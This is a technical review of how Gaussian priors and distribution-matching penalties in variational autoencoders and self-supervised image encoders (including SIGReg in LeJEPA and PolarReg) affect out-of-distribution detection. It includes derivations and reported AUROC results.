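Post-hoc methods use the embeddings as training left them, whereas the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in 2013, is trained to push its embeddings towards a prior, usually the standard isotropic Gaussian. It needs no class labels, and a second network can turn samples from the Gaussian into new images. However, VAEs have often been poor at detecting out-of-distribution data. Researchers have tried to improve detection by changing the prior, the score or both, but when a comparison changes both, it is hard to tell which one helped.

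For an input $x$, the encoder produces a vector of means $\mu$ and a vector of standard deviations $\sigma$, each with $d$ entries. Together they define a small Gaussian, $q(u \mid x)$. Training draws the embedding from it as $u = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second network, the *decoder*, then reconstructs the input from $u$. The two networks train together to maximise

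$$\mathcal L(x) = \mathbb E_{q(u\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid u)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr).$$

The first term is high when the reconstruction is close to the input. The second is a penalty, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages $\log\bigl(q(u\mid x)/p(u)\bigr)$ over draws from $q(u \mid x)$ and is zero only if the input's distribution equals the prior $p(u)$. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood that the model assigns to $x$, so it is often called the likelihood bound. For a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty has a closed form:

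$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

An embedding entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats to the KL penalty. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but if it has those values for every input, it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the input. Good reconstruction requires the distributions for different inputs to be narrow and far apart, while the penalty pulls them all toward the standard Gaussian.

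### What the penalty measures

The penalty applies to each input separately, but a detector that relies on the prior needs the aggregate distribution $q(u)$ to match it. Averaging the penalty over the training data, and multiplying and dividing by $q(u)$ inside the logarithm, relates the two:

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{q(u\mid x)}{q(u)}\right]}_{I(x;\,u)} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q(u)\,\|\,p(u))}.$$

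The first part is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the embedding reveals about which input produced it. The second is the mismatch between the aggregate distribution and the prior. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to explain where VAE detectors fail. Three simple encoders with one-entry embeddings show how the penalty's split between the two parts can vary.

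| Encoder | Penalty | Information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means spread as a Gaussian of variance 0.99, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Mean 2.15, standard deviation 1 for every input | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

Neither part of the penalty can be negative, so a penalty near zero guarantees that the distribution of embeddings closely matches the prior. But this match is useless because the embedding then carries almost no information about the input, and an X-ray could get the same embedding as a photograph. The second encoder matches the prior perfectly and still distinguishes its inputs, yet it has the same penalty as the third, which neither matches the prior nor distinguishes its inputs.

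Two related methods penalise only the mismatch. An *adversarial autoencoder* trains a third network, a discriminator, to tell the embeddings of training inputs from samples of the prior, and trains the encoder to make them indistinguishable. A *Wasserstein autoencoder* minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\bigl[c(x,\hat x)\bigr] + \lambda\, D\bigl(q(u),\,p(u)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the reconstruction error between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. A discriminator can supply $D$. So can a statistic that compares a batch of embeddings with a batch of prior samples, for example by checking whether pairs are as similar across the batches as within them. Under either method, the second encoder in the table would pay nothing. The encoder can even map each input to a single point without noise, as long as the points together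 follow the prior.

### Five scores from one model

A trained VAE offers several detection scores, in each of which a higher value means more unusual.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prior log-density, negated | $-\mathbb E_{q(u\mid x)}[\log p(u)]$ |
| KL of the single-input distribution | $\mathrm{KL}(q(u\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(u))$ |
| Likelihood bound, negated | $-\mathcal L(x)$ |
| Likelihood regret | $\mathcal L_{\text{refitted to }x}(x) - \mathcal L(x)$ |
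| Nearest neighbours among encoded means | average distance from $\mu(x)$ to the $k$ closest training means |

With a standard Gaussian prior, the prior log-density score is $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2)$ plus a constant. Embeddings that lie too close to the origin therefore get low scores and pass as in-distribution, as happens near the mean of any Gaussian scored by log-density. The KL score subtracts the entropy of $q(u\mid x)$, so it also rises when the encoder's output is unusually narrow. However, an unfamiliar image gets the lowest possible KL score if the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for it.

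The likelihood bound also includes the reconstruction error, which is summed over hundreds or thousands of pixels and can easily outweigh the prior term. *Likelihood regret* compares the trained model with a copy fine-tuned on the one input being tested. If the bound improves a lot, the original model described the input poorly. The comparison largely removes the effect of how easy an image is to describe in general, but it requires optimisation for every input. Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoder*, ran 100 gradient steps per image and processed 2.5 images per second, compared with about 41,000 for a single pass through their own model. The neighbour score does not use the prior, which affects it only through the arrangement of the embeddings.

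### Moving the prior's peak

Much of the work on repairs starts from the finding that a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) often gives higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to clothing. Generative models tend to do this with simpler images from outside the training distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to the Gaussian prior's single peak. If the data form separate clusters, a smooth map from a single-peaked distribution onto them has to stretch part of that distribution across the gaps, so the gaps get high likelihood too. They showed this with a normalizing flow trained on two clusters in the plane. Its average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training data and −4.87 for a tight clump of out-of-distribution points that hardly overlapped them.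 When the prior had two peaks, the clump's average fell to −40.

For images, they fixed a mixture of Gaussians as the prior and used labels or a clustering algorithm to assign each training image to one component. When training on trousers and sneakers, they centred the two components at +75 and −75 along the first coordinate, each with variance 1. If an out-of-distribution image's embedding is 40 units from the nearer centre, its log-density under the prior is 800 nats lower than at that centre. The average negative log-likelihood of the digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 nats, and the likelihood of the clothing depended little on the distance between the components.

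The score was always the likelihood, so this gain comes from the prior. Simpler data for each component doesn't fully explain it, because a model with one Gaussian, trained on sneakers alone, gave the digits 1,578 nats. But Kamoi and Kobayashi report likelihoods rather than AUROC, and the method relies on compact, well-separated groups. Even a single class of CIFAR-10 was too varied, so they had to split two classes into clusters and keep one from each. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex data.

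Floto, Kremer and Nica (2023), in *The Tilted Variational Autoencoder*, move the peak from the origin to a sphere. Their *tilted Gaussian* multiplies the standard density by $e^{\tau\|u\|}$, and completing the square gives

$$p_\tau(u) \propto e^{\tau\|u\|}\,e^{-\|u\|^2/2} \propto e^{-\frac12(\|u\|-\tau)^2}.$$

The density is now highest at radius $\tau$. With the encoder's standard deviations fixed at 1, the penalty becomes approximately $\tfrac12(\|\mu\| - r^*)^2$ plus a constant, where $r^*$ is the norm at which the exact penalty is smallest. Embeddings can spread over the whole sphere without increasing the penalty.

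Floto and colleagues argue that a Gaussian has too little room near its peak. In their ten-dimensional VAE for Fashion-MNIST, only 21% of the encoded points lay where the density was at least a quarter of its maximum. But a Gaussian puts only 1.4% of its samples there, so the region held about fifteen times as many points as the prior predicts. (Some excess is expected if the points are encoder means without their noise.) The better argument for the tilt is that it gives typical samples high density. With $\tau$ = 25, the corresponding region holds 88.5% of the prior's probability and 99.9% of the encoded points.

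They also point out that the penalty can no longer reach zero, and interpret its minimum as a guaranteed amount of information in each embedding. The decomposition doesn't support that interpretation. If the encoder sent every input to the same point at radius $r^*$, the penalty would be at its minimum, but the information would be zero and the whole penalty would be mismatch. The tilt lets the encoder keep embeddings apart with little extra penalty, but only the reconstruction term trains it to do so.

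The score is still the negated likelihood bound, but the new prior changes its formula to

$$S(x) = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \tfrac12\bigl(\|u\| - r^*\bigr)^2 .$$

The second term is a two-sided norm test, whereas the standard Gaussian gave a one-sided test, so changing the prior also changes the score. Floto and colleagues didn't try a two-sided test on an ordinary VAE, which would have separated the effect of the prior from that of the score. They also tried Gaussians with a larger variance, and combined both priors with a second score, the *Will-It-Move test*. This test fine-tunes the model on a batch of unknown inputs, pulling them towards a different prior while holding the training data in place. It then flags the inputs that moved. The table gives AUROC.

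| Training data → OOD data | Gaussian | Gaussian, variance 10 | Tilted | Gaussian + moving | Tilted + moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → digits | 0.375 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → digits | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.209 | 0.417 | 0.143 | 0.940 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 → scenes | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.676 | 0.767 | 0.877 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
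| CIFAR-10 → single-colour images | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a wider Gaussian achieved nearly all of the tilted prior's improvement in detecting digits. In models trained on CIFAR-10, the tilt helped with digits, scenes and faces, but it made house numbers and single-colour images even harder to detect. The moving test made both of these detectable with either prior, so that gain comes mainly from the score. The Gaussian and tilted columns also differ in reconstruction loss, because the baselines used cross-entropy and the tilted model used squared error, as Floto and colleagues explain in their 2021 version.

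The moving test gave near-perfect results, but it involved fine-tuning the model on examples of the data it had to detect. Each fine-tuning batch contained 256 training images, 256 new in-distribution images and 256 OOD images, without labels showing which of the new images were OOD. A detector that receives one input at a time doesn't have such a batch. Fine-tuning also cut the speed to about one image every two seconds.

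### Learning the prior from the data

If the aggregate distribution doesn't match the prior, another remedy is to leave the embeddings where they are and replace the prior. Li and colleagues train an ordinary VAE with 200-entry embeddings, fit a recurrent network $\hat q(u)$ to the embeddings of the training data, and put it into the likelihood bound in place of the Gaussian:

$$S(x) = -\mathbb E_{q(u\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid u)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,\hat q(u)\bigr).$$

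The encoder and decoder don't change, so any gain comes from the score, and the method is a post-hoc density fit applied to a VAE. It also tests how well the original penalty worked, because if the aggregate distribution had matched the Gaussian, the fitted prior would have been nearly the same Gaussian and the results would hardly have changed.

The full detector, called Resultant, adds a correction for image complexity. It counts how many components a standard matrix decomposition needs to reproduce the image to a set accuracy, and rates images as more likely to be in-distribution when their count is close to the training average. The correction uses only the pixels, not the embedding. The AUROC figures below separate the two parts and include likelihood regret.

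| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood bound | Refitted prior | Complexity correction | Both | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → digits | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.077 | 0.244 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.349 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.705 |
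| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.948 |

For clothing against digits, the mismatch was clearly the main problem. For the two CIFAR sets against house numbers, the refitted prior alone stayed below chance, and most of the improvement came from the pixels. The last row shows why Li and colleagues insist that a new score should never do worse than the plain bound. Likelihood regret helped on the hard pairs but did worse than the bound on an easy one. Li and colleagues argue that refitting can't hurt, but this assumes that OOD embeddings fit the learned prior worse than they fit the Gaussian. The assumption held in these tests, but the training data can't guarantee it.

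Alessi, Ansuini and Rodríguez (2025), in *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)*, instead use the data's density in training. They project the training images onto their *d* directions of largest variance, estimate each image's log-density $\rho_i$ there with a neighbour-based method, and penalize the difference between $\rho_i$ and the prior log-density of the image's embedding. Images from crowded regions of the data should then be embedded in dense regions of the prior. A trainable prior, such as a Gaussian mixture, also moves towards the crowded regions. A second version of the method uses a normalizing flow to correct for how the encoder stretches space, which the first version ignores.

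They trained on digits, tested on clothing, and compared the average prior log-density of the two. With the fixed Gaussian prior and no density penalty, clothing scored 0.5 nats higher than digits, which is the wrong order for out-of-distribution detection. Adding the penalty reduced this gap to almost zero but didn't reverse it. With a trainable mixture as the prior, clothing scored 2.8 nats lower than digits without the penalty and 3.6 nats lower with it.

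All of these comparisons use the same score, so the gain comes from training, mostly from the more flexible prior. The remaining 0.8 nats may not be a real improvement, because the scores of ordinary digits also became more spread out, and the gap was about 1.1 standard deviations of those scores with or without the penalty. With another trainable prior, the direct penalty made the gap smaller. The flow-corrected version made clothing score higher than digits under both trainable priors.

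Alessi and colleagues report average shifts rather than AUROC, and they say their results cover only simple data and small models. The test pair is also easy to separate, so there is little room for improvement. The full likelihood bound was about 1,000 nats lower for clothing in every version, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the plain bound already separated the same pair with an AUROC of 0.999.

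### Hyperspherical coordinates

The neighbour score's formula doesn't depend on the prior, which makes the prior's effect easier to isolate. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to test whether a Gaussian is a good target. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian are nearly perpendicular to one another, so ordinary embeddings lie far apart and distance doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar one. Ascarate and colleagues therefore gather the ordinary embeddings into a small patch of the sphere.

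Their method rewrites the encoder's means as a radius and $d-1$ angles $\varphi_k$, and replaces the KL penalty with one on the averages and standard deviations over each training batch. For the angles of the means it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\Bigl[\alpha_k\bigl(\mathrm{mean}(\cos\varphi_k) - a_k\bigr)^2 + \beta_k\bigl(\mathrm{sd}(\cos\varphi_k) - b_k\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are targets and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are weights. Setting every $a_k$ to 1 pulls the embeddings towards one pole. Similar terms control the encoder's standard deviations and the radius, whose target is $\sqrt d$. Because the penalty uses batch statistics, it acts on a rough summary of the aggregate distribution and not on each input alone.

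Compressing all the angles reduces the volume of the patch much more than compressing only the first. For small angles, shrinking them all by a factor $s$ multiplies the volume by $s^{d(d-1)/2}$, whereas shrinking only the first multiplies it by $s^{d-1}$. In 20 dimensions, reducing all the angles by 5% leaves 0.006% of the volume, while reducing only the first by 5% leaves 38%.

They tested the method on pictures from a Mars rover, where the task is to find unusual terrain, and on Galaxy Zoo, where the anomalous galaxies are those that at least 90% of volunteers had called odd. All rows of the table use the average distance to the three nearest neighbours as the score.

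| Representation | Mars AUROC | Mars FPR95 | Galaxies AUROC | Galaxies FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.669 | 63% | 0.740 | 80% |
| Autoencoder without a prior | 0.681 | 64% | 0.754 | 72% |
| VAE with Gaussian prior | 0.664 | 66% | 0.741 | 77% |
| One angle compressed | 0.712 | 63% | 0.773 | 82% |
| All angles compressed | 0.764 | 62% | 0.789 | 80% |

The gain in AUROC comes from the changed target, although the standard and compressed models that Ascarate and colleagues plot for Mars also differ in embedding length (768 and 256 entries). On the galaxies, FPR95 got worse as AUROC improved, so the compressed model would be the worse choice for an operator who must accept 95% of ordinary galaxies. The Gaussian prior itself gave no benefit. The VAE did slightly worse than an autoencoder with no prior, and about as well as comparing raw pixels.

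### A prior for driving video

In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) built a detector for dangerous motion around a self-driving car. It converts seven consecutive video frames into optical flow, the apparent movement of each point in the picture. Two encoders turn the horizontal and vertical movement into 12 entries each. Ordinary flow values clustered tightly around zero, so Feng and colleagues set the prior's variance from the data. For simulated driving, they used 0.01 for horizontal movement and 0.005 for vertical movement.

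With a variance that small, the KL penalty becomes unstable, because it divides the squared means by the variance and so multiplies them by up to 200. They replaced it with a squared Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians is

$$\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_j (\sigma_j - \sigma_p)^2,$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the prior's standard deviation. They call the model a Wasserstein autoencoder, but this penalty compares the prior with each input's own distribution and not with the aggregate. In that respect it works like a VAE with a different distance. The same distance, summed over both encoders, is the detection score.

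Their experiments change the distance first, then the prior. On simulated hazards such as crashes and cars cutting in, 48% of alarms were correct with KL and the standard prior when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the hazards. Switching to the Wasserstein distance raised this to 67%, and adding the data-derived prior raised it to 83%. The switch to Wasserstein changed both the training penalty and the score, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gain. For artificial rain, the Wasserstein distance alone made detection much worse, and adding the data-derived prior recovered most of the loss.

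The choice of input mattered at least as much. Even with KL and the standard prior, the flow-based detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of simulated hazard, while two earlier VAE detectors using single colour images reached at most 0.81. The score depends only on the embedding, so the deployed version can leave out the decoder. With its weights compressed to 8-bit integers, it took 58 milliseconds per detection on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and detected about as well as the full-precision model.

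## Gaussian targets for encoders trained without a decoder

A VAE can drop its decoder after training, as the driving detector did, but needs it during training because reconstruction forces different inputs to have different embeddings. Reconstruction also makes the encoder keep details that hardly matter for recognising what a picture shows, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind an animal. Many newer encoders therefore learn with neither a decoder nor labels, a form of *self-supervised* training. They still need something to keep the embeddings of different inputs apart, and a Gaussian target can do this.

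Training starts by making several *views* of each image, for example by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The encoder then learns to give all views of an image nearly the same embedding. Let $u_i^v$ be the embedding of view $v$ of image $i$, and $m_i$ the mean over that image's $V$ views. For a batch of $N$ images, the agreement term is

$$\frac{1}{NVd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|u_i^v-m_i\|^2 .$$

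In *complete collapse*, the encoder gives every image the same embedding, which makes this term zero. In *dimensional collapse*, the embeddings differ but lie in a subspace with fewer than *d* dimensions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) lists the usual safeguards, including pushing the embeddings of different images apart, removing correlations between embedding entries, and taking the training targets from a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder. The paper compares designing such safeguards to Whac-A-Mole, with new problems appearing as old ones are fixed.

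A single penalty that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian with equal variance in all *d* directions prevents them from collapsing to a point or into a lower-dimensional subspace.

### Discriminators and added noise

Deep InfoMax, which Hjelm and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an encoder $f$ to maximise the mutual information between the input and its embedding. To make the embeddings follow a prior $p$ as well, it uses a discriminator, like an adversarial autoencoder. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a vector came from the prior, and the two networks train against each other:

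$$\min_f \max_D\; \mathbb E_{u\sim p}[\log D(u)] + \mathbb E_x[\log(1-D(f(x)))].$$

Once the embeddings follow $p$, even the best discriminator can do no better than chance at distinguishing them from samples of $p$. However, this method needs an extra network, and training the encoder and discriminator against each other is harder than optimising a single loss.

Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax*, replace the discriminator with noise. They normalise each embedding entry to mean 0 and variance 1, and add independent Gaussian noise $Z$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $u$ be the embedding of an image before the noise and $u'$ the embedding of an altered view. The encoder maximises the mutual information between $u'$ and the noisy embedding $u+Z$, which equals

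$$I(u';\,u+Z) = h(u+Z) - h(Z) - I(u+Z;\,u\mid u').$$

Here $h$ is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The noise level fixes $h(Z)$. The last term is information about the original's embedding that the view's embedding lacks, and it vanishes if the view's embedding determines the original's. Maximising the whole expression therefore rewards agreement between views and high entropy. For fixed variances, the isotropic Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution, which leads to the theorem

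$$I(u';\,u+Z) \le \frac d2 \log\left(1+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Equality holds exactly when the views agree in this sense and the clean embeddings follow a standard Gaussian. (The proof assumes that the alterations sometimes leave an image unchanged.)

Without noise, the mutual information may have no finite maximum, so the encoder could keep increasing it without making the embeddings Gaussian. But noise also limits how much information the embeddings can carry. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With two-entry embeddings, the limit is 4.6 nats at $\sigma$ = 0.1 but only 1.6 at $\sigma$ = 0.5, which is too little. With 512 entries, the limit at $\sigma$ = 0.5 is about 412 nats, so the noise should reduce a classifier's accuracy very little.

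The experiments fit this calculation. With two-entry embeddings of handwritten digits, more noise made the embeddings more Gaussian up to a point. Beyond that point, too little information got through and the embeddings got worse. Butakov and colleagues describe the trade-off with classification accuracy as moderate for small embeddings and negligible for larger ones. They added noise to VICReg, a self-supervised method that already decorrelates embedding entries, and trained it on ImageNet-1k with 2,048-entry embeddings. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 67.4% accuracy without noise and 67.2% at $\sigma$ = 0.2. On CIFAR-100, a little noise raised VICReg's accuracy from 65.7% to 68.9%.

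Those accuracies don't show how Gaussian the large embeddings became. Butakov and colleagues mention outlier detection as a reason to match a distribution, but their experiments cover classification, clustering and image generation.

### LeJEPA and random projections

To check whether their embeddings were Gaussian, Butakov and colleagues projected them onto random directions and tested each one-dimensional result. Balestriero and LeCun use a check of this kind as the training penalty. Their method, LeJEPA, adds it to the agreement term and needs no other safeguard. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of encoders that learn to predict one view's embedding from another's.)

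They chose the isotropic Gaussian for its effect on later prediction tasks, not for detection. Suppose someone freezes the encoder and fits a linear predictor to $N$ labelled embeddings by least squares. If the embeddings have variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$ and the labels have noise variance $s^2$, the variances of the fitted weights add up to about

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_k \frac1{\lambda_k}.$$

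If two directions each have variance 1, the sum over $k$ is 2. If their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, the total variance is the same but the sum is 5.6, because the predictor learns little about a direction in which the data hardly vary. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice when nobody knows which directions a future task will need.

This favours isotropy but no particular shape. The argument for a Gaussian is based on predictors that average the labels of nearby embeddings. Where the density changes steeply, more neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under smoothness conditions and for a fixed overall variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this bias. The argument concerns the worst case over all possible tasks. Das and Chaudhari object that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances.

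The penalty, *sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation* (SIGReg), rests on the Cramér–Wold theorem. It implies that a random vector is standard Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every unit vector is standard normal. For each batch, SIGReg draws random unit vectors $a$, called *slices*, projects the embeddings onto each, and computes

$$\varphi_a(t) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,it\,a^\top u_j}.$$

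This is the *empirical characteristic function*. Its real and imaginary parts are the average cosine and sine of the projections after multiplication by $t$. For a standard normal distribution, the average cosine is $e^{-t^2/2}$ and the average sine is zero. The *Epps–Pulley statistic* adds up the squared differences,

$$T(a) = N\int w(t)\,\bigl|\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\bigr|^2\,dt,$$

where the weight $w(t)$ fades as $t$ moves away from zero. SIGReg is the average of $T(a)$ over the slices. If every embedding collapsed to the origin, the average cosine at $t$ = 1 would be 1 instead of 0.61, and the penalty would be large.

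Balestriero and LeCun also considered more familiar tests. A fixed number of moments (mean, variance, skewness and so on) doesn't determine the distribution, and matching high moments makes the gradients unstable. Tests based on the cumulative distribution require sorting, which is awkward to split across processors. The characteristic function is a plain average over the embeddings, so it is easy to split, and the gradient of the test statistic based on it stays bounded however extreme the embeddings are.

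A few hundred slices cover very little of a high-dimensional sphere, but SIGReg draws new ones at every training step. In the LeJEPA experiments, 16 new slices per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. Balestriero and LeCun took 100 samples from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian and rearranged two coordinates into an X shape. Gradient descent on SIGReg, with only ten new slices per step, moved the points back towards a Gaussian.

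Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues, in *KerJEPA*, connect SIGReg to older methods by showing that it approximates a sliced version of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the statistic that compares pairs within and across batches in some Wasserstein autoencoders. LeJEPA therefore matches the aggregate distribution to a prior, with agreement between views in place of reconstruction. It trains encoders well. A linear classifier on a frozen large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k.

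### Collapsed batches that pass the test

In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari showed that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with *d* = 64, restricted each batch to a random *r*-dimensional subspace, and moved the points within it by gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. A batch passed if its SIGReg value was below the 95th percentile of 1,000 control batches drawn from a true Gaussian. With *r* = 48, every collapsed batch passed, with a lower value than any control batch. With *r* = 32, where half of the dimensions are missing, 90% passed.

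Random projections hide the missing dimensions. If the embeddings fill only 32 of 64 dimensions but keep a total variance of 64, each remaining dimension has variance 2. A random slice has about half of its squared length in those dimensions, so the projected variance is about 2 × ½ = 1, just as for the full Gaussian. It differs slightly from slice to slice, with a standard deviation that Das and Chaudhari derive for a Gaussian with equal variances in *r* dimensions:

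$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}}.$$

This is 0.17 for *r* = 32 and 0.10 for *r* = 48. But the variance of 256 draws from a standard normal also fluctuates, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/256}$, or 0.09, so a moderate collapse is hard to tell from sampling noise. Adding slices doesn't help, because they all project the same 256 embeddings. Larger batches make the collapse easier to detect, and with 1,024 embeddings SIGReg rejected the batches with *r* = 48.

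The accepted batches are a worst case, since Das and Chaudhari optimised them to pass. Training also minimises SIGReg, however, so an encoder could drift towards similar solutions. To find out, they measured the *participation ratio*, an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_k\lambda_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The ratio equals *d* if all the variances are equal and is lower otherwise. An encoder was trained with SIGReg and *d* = 64 on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. On 10,000 validation images, the ratio was 23 after 40 passes through the training data and 40 after 200 passes. Embeddings from an exact Gaussian would have given a ratio just under 64.

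### Why ambiguous images get short embeddings

A stricter penalty wouldn't make the embeddings Gaussian without a fight, because the agreement term pulls the other way. Suppose that all views of image $i$ have the same norm $\rho_i$, which Das and Chaudhari found to be nearly true in trained encoders. Let $D_i$ be the image's *view disagreement*, the sum of squared distances between the views' directions and their mean. The agreement term then becomes

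$$\frac1{NVd}\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i .$$

The encoder can reduce its loss by giving ambiguous images shorter embeddings, even if the norms must follow the chi distribution exactly. Suppose a clear photograph has a disagreement of 0.1, an ambiguous one has 0.5, and one of their embeddings must have norm 15 and the other 17. If the clear photograph gets the longer embedding, the sum of squared norm times disagreement is 17² × 0.1 + 15² × 0.5 = 141. If the ambiguous one does, the sum is 167, although the distribution of norms is the same.

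Ambiguous images tend to lie between classes and clear ones near the class centres, so an embedding's norm comes to depend on its direction, whereas the two are independent in a standard Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari confirmed this dependence in encoders trained with SIGReg, where embeddings farther from the mean direction of their class had smaller norms. They also attribute LeJEPA's sensitivity to its settings to this conflict with the Gaussian target. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing only the penalty's weight changed accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points.

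Their replacement, *PolarReg*, keeps the Gaussian's distribution of norms and its uniform directions but drops the requirement that the two be independent. It uses two penalties:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}} = \operatorname{mean}_r\bigl(\rho_{(r)}-q_r\bigr)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{dir}} = \operatorname{mean}_r\bigl(s_{(r)}-c_r\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\rho_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest norm in the batch, and $q_r$ is the matching quantile of the chi distribution. $s_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest inner product between the directions of two images, and $c_r$ is the matching quantile for directions spread uniformly over the sphere. The final version of PolarReg combines the two into a target position for each embedding and pulls the embedding towards it. This let Das and Chaudhari use the same settings in every experiment.

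The directional penalty detects the collapsed batches. For uniform directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared inner product is 1/64, or 0.0156. For 256 directions in a 32-dimensional subspace, it is at least 0.0275 in any arrangement. The difference is nearly a hundred times the standard deviation of this average across batches of uniform directions.

Removing the independence requirement also improved accuracy. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9%. The two new penalties reached 80.0% when combined with a third that enforced independence, and 81.0% without it. The final PolarReg reached 82.4%. On ImageNet-1k, a mid-sized vision transformer reached 76.7% with PolarReg and 75.7% with VISReg, a LeJEPA variant that compares the projections differently. iBOT, an older method with heuristic safeguards, reached 79.8% with the same architecture and number of training passes, so training embeddings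 to follow a known distribution may still reduce accuracy somewhat.

Das and Chaudhari prove that embeddings with these two distributions can't collapse, however their norm and direction are related. At *d* = 256, the mean squared projection onto any direction lies between 0.88 and 1.12. Real encoders match the two distributions only approximately. With an early version of PolarReg on Tiny-ImageNet-200, the participation ratio was 49 to 53, better than with SIGReg but short of 64. SPHERE-JEPA (2026) moves SIGReg's target to the sphere, so the norm can no longer be used as a detection score.

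### Detecting unfamiliar images by their short embeddings

Das and Chaudhari's lower-tail norm test is based on the assumption that unfamiliar images get short embeddings, as ambiguous images do. They tried it on a vision transformer trained with PolarReg on ImageNet-1k, with *d* = 256 and the 50,000 validation images as in-distribution data.

A detector that flags low Gaussian density gives higher scores to embeddings with larger norms, so it ranks all images in exactly the opposite order to the short-norm test. Its AUROC is therefore one minus that of the short-norm test. The last column of the table follows from this relation.

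| OOD images | AUROC, flagging short norms | AUROC, flagging low density (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, mild blur (1 pixel) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs, strong blur (4 pixels) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Photographs, contrast halved | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs, contrast cut to a tenth | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Photographs averaged over 4 × 4 blocks | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Photographs averaged over 8 × 8 blocks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
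| Galaxies | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Retina scans | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Scoring images by the density of their embeddings under the target is far worse than guessing on nine of the eleven sets and no better than guessing on the other two. JEPA-SCORE, the density estimate that Balestriero and colleagues propose for encoders of this kind, can rank images differently because it measures how strongly the encoder stretches the space around an input.

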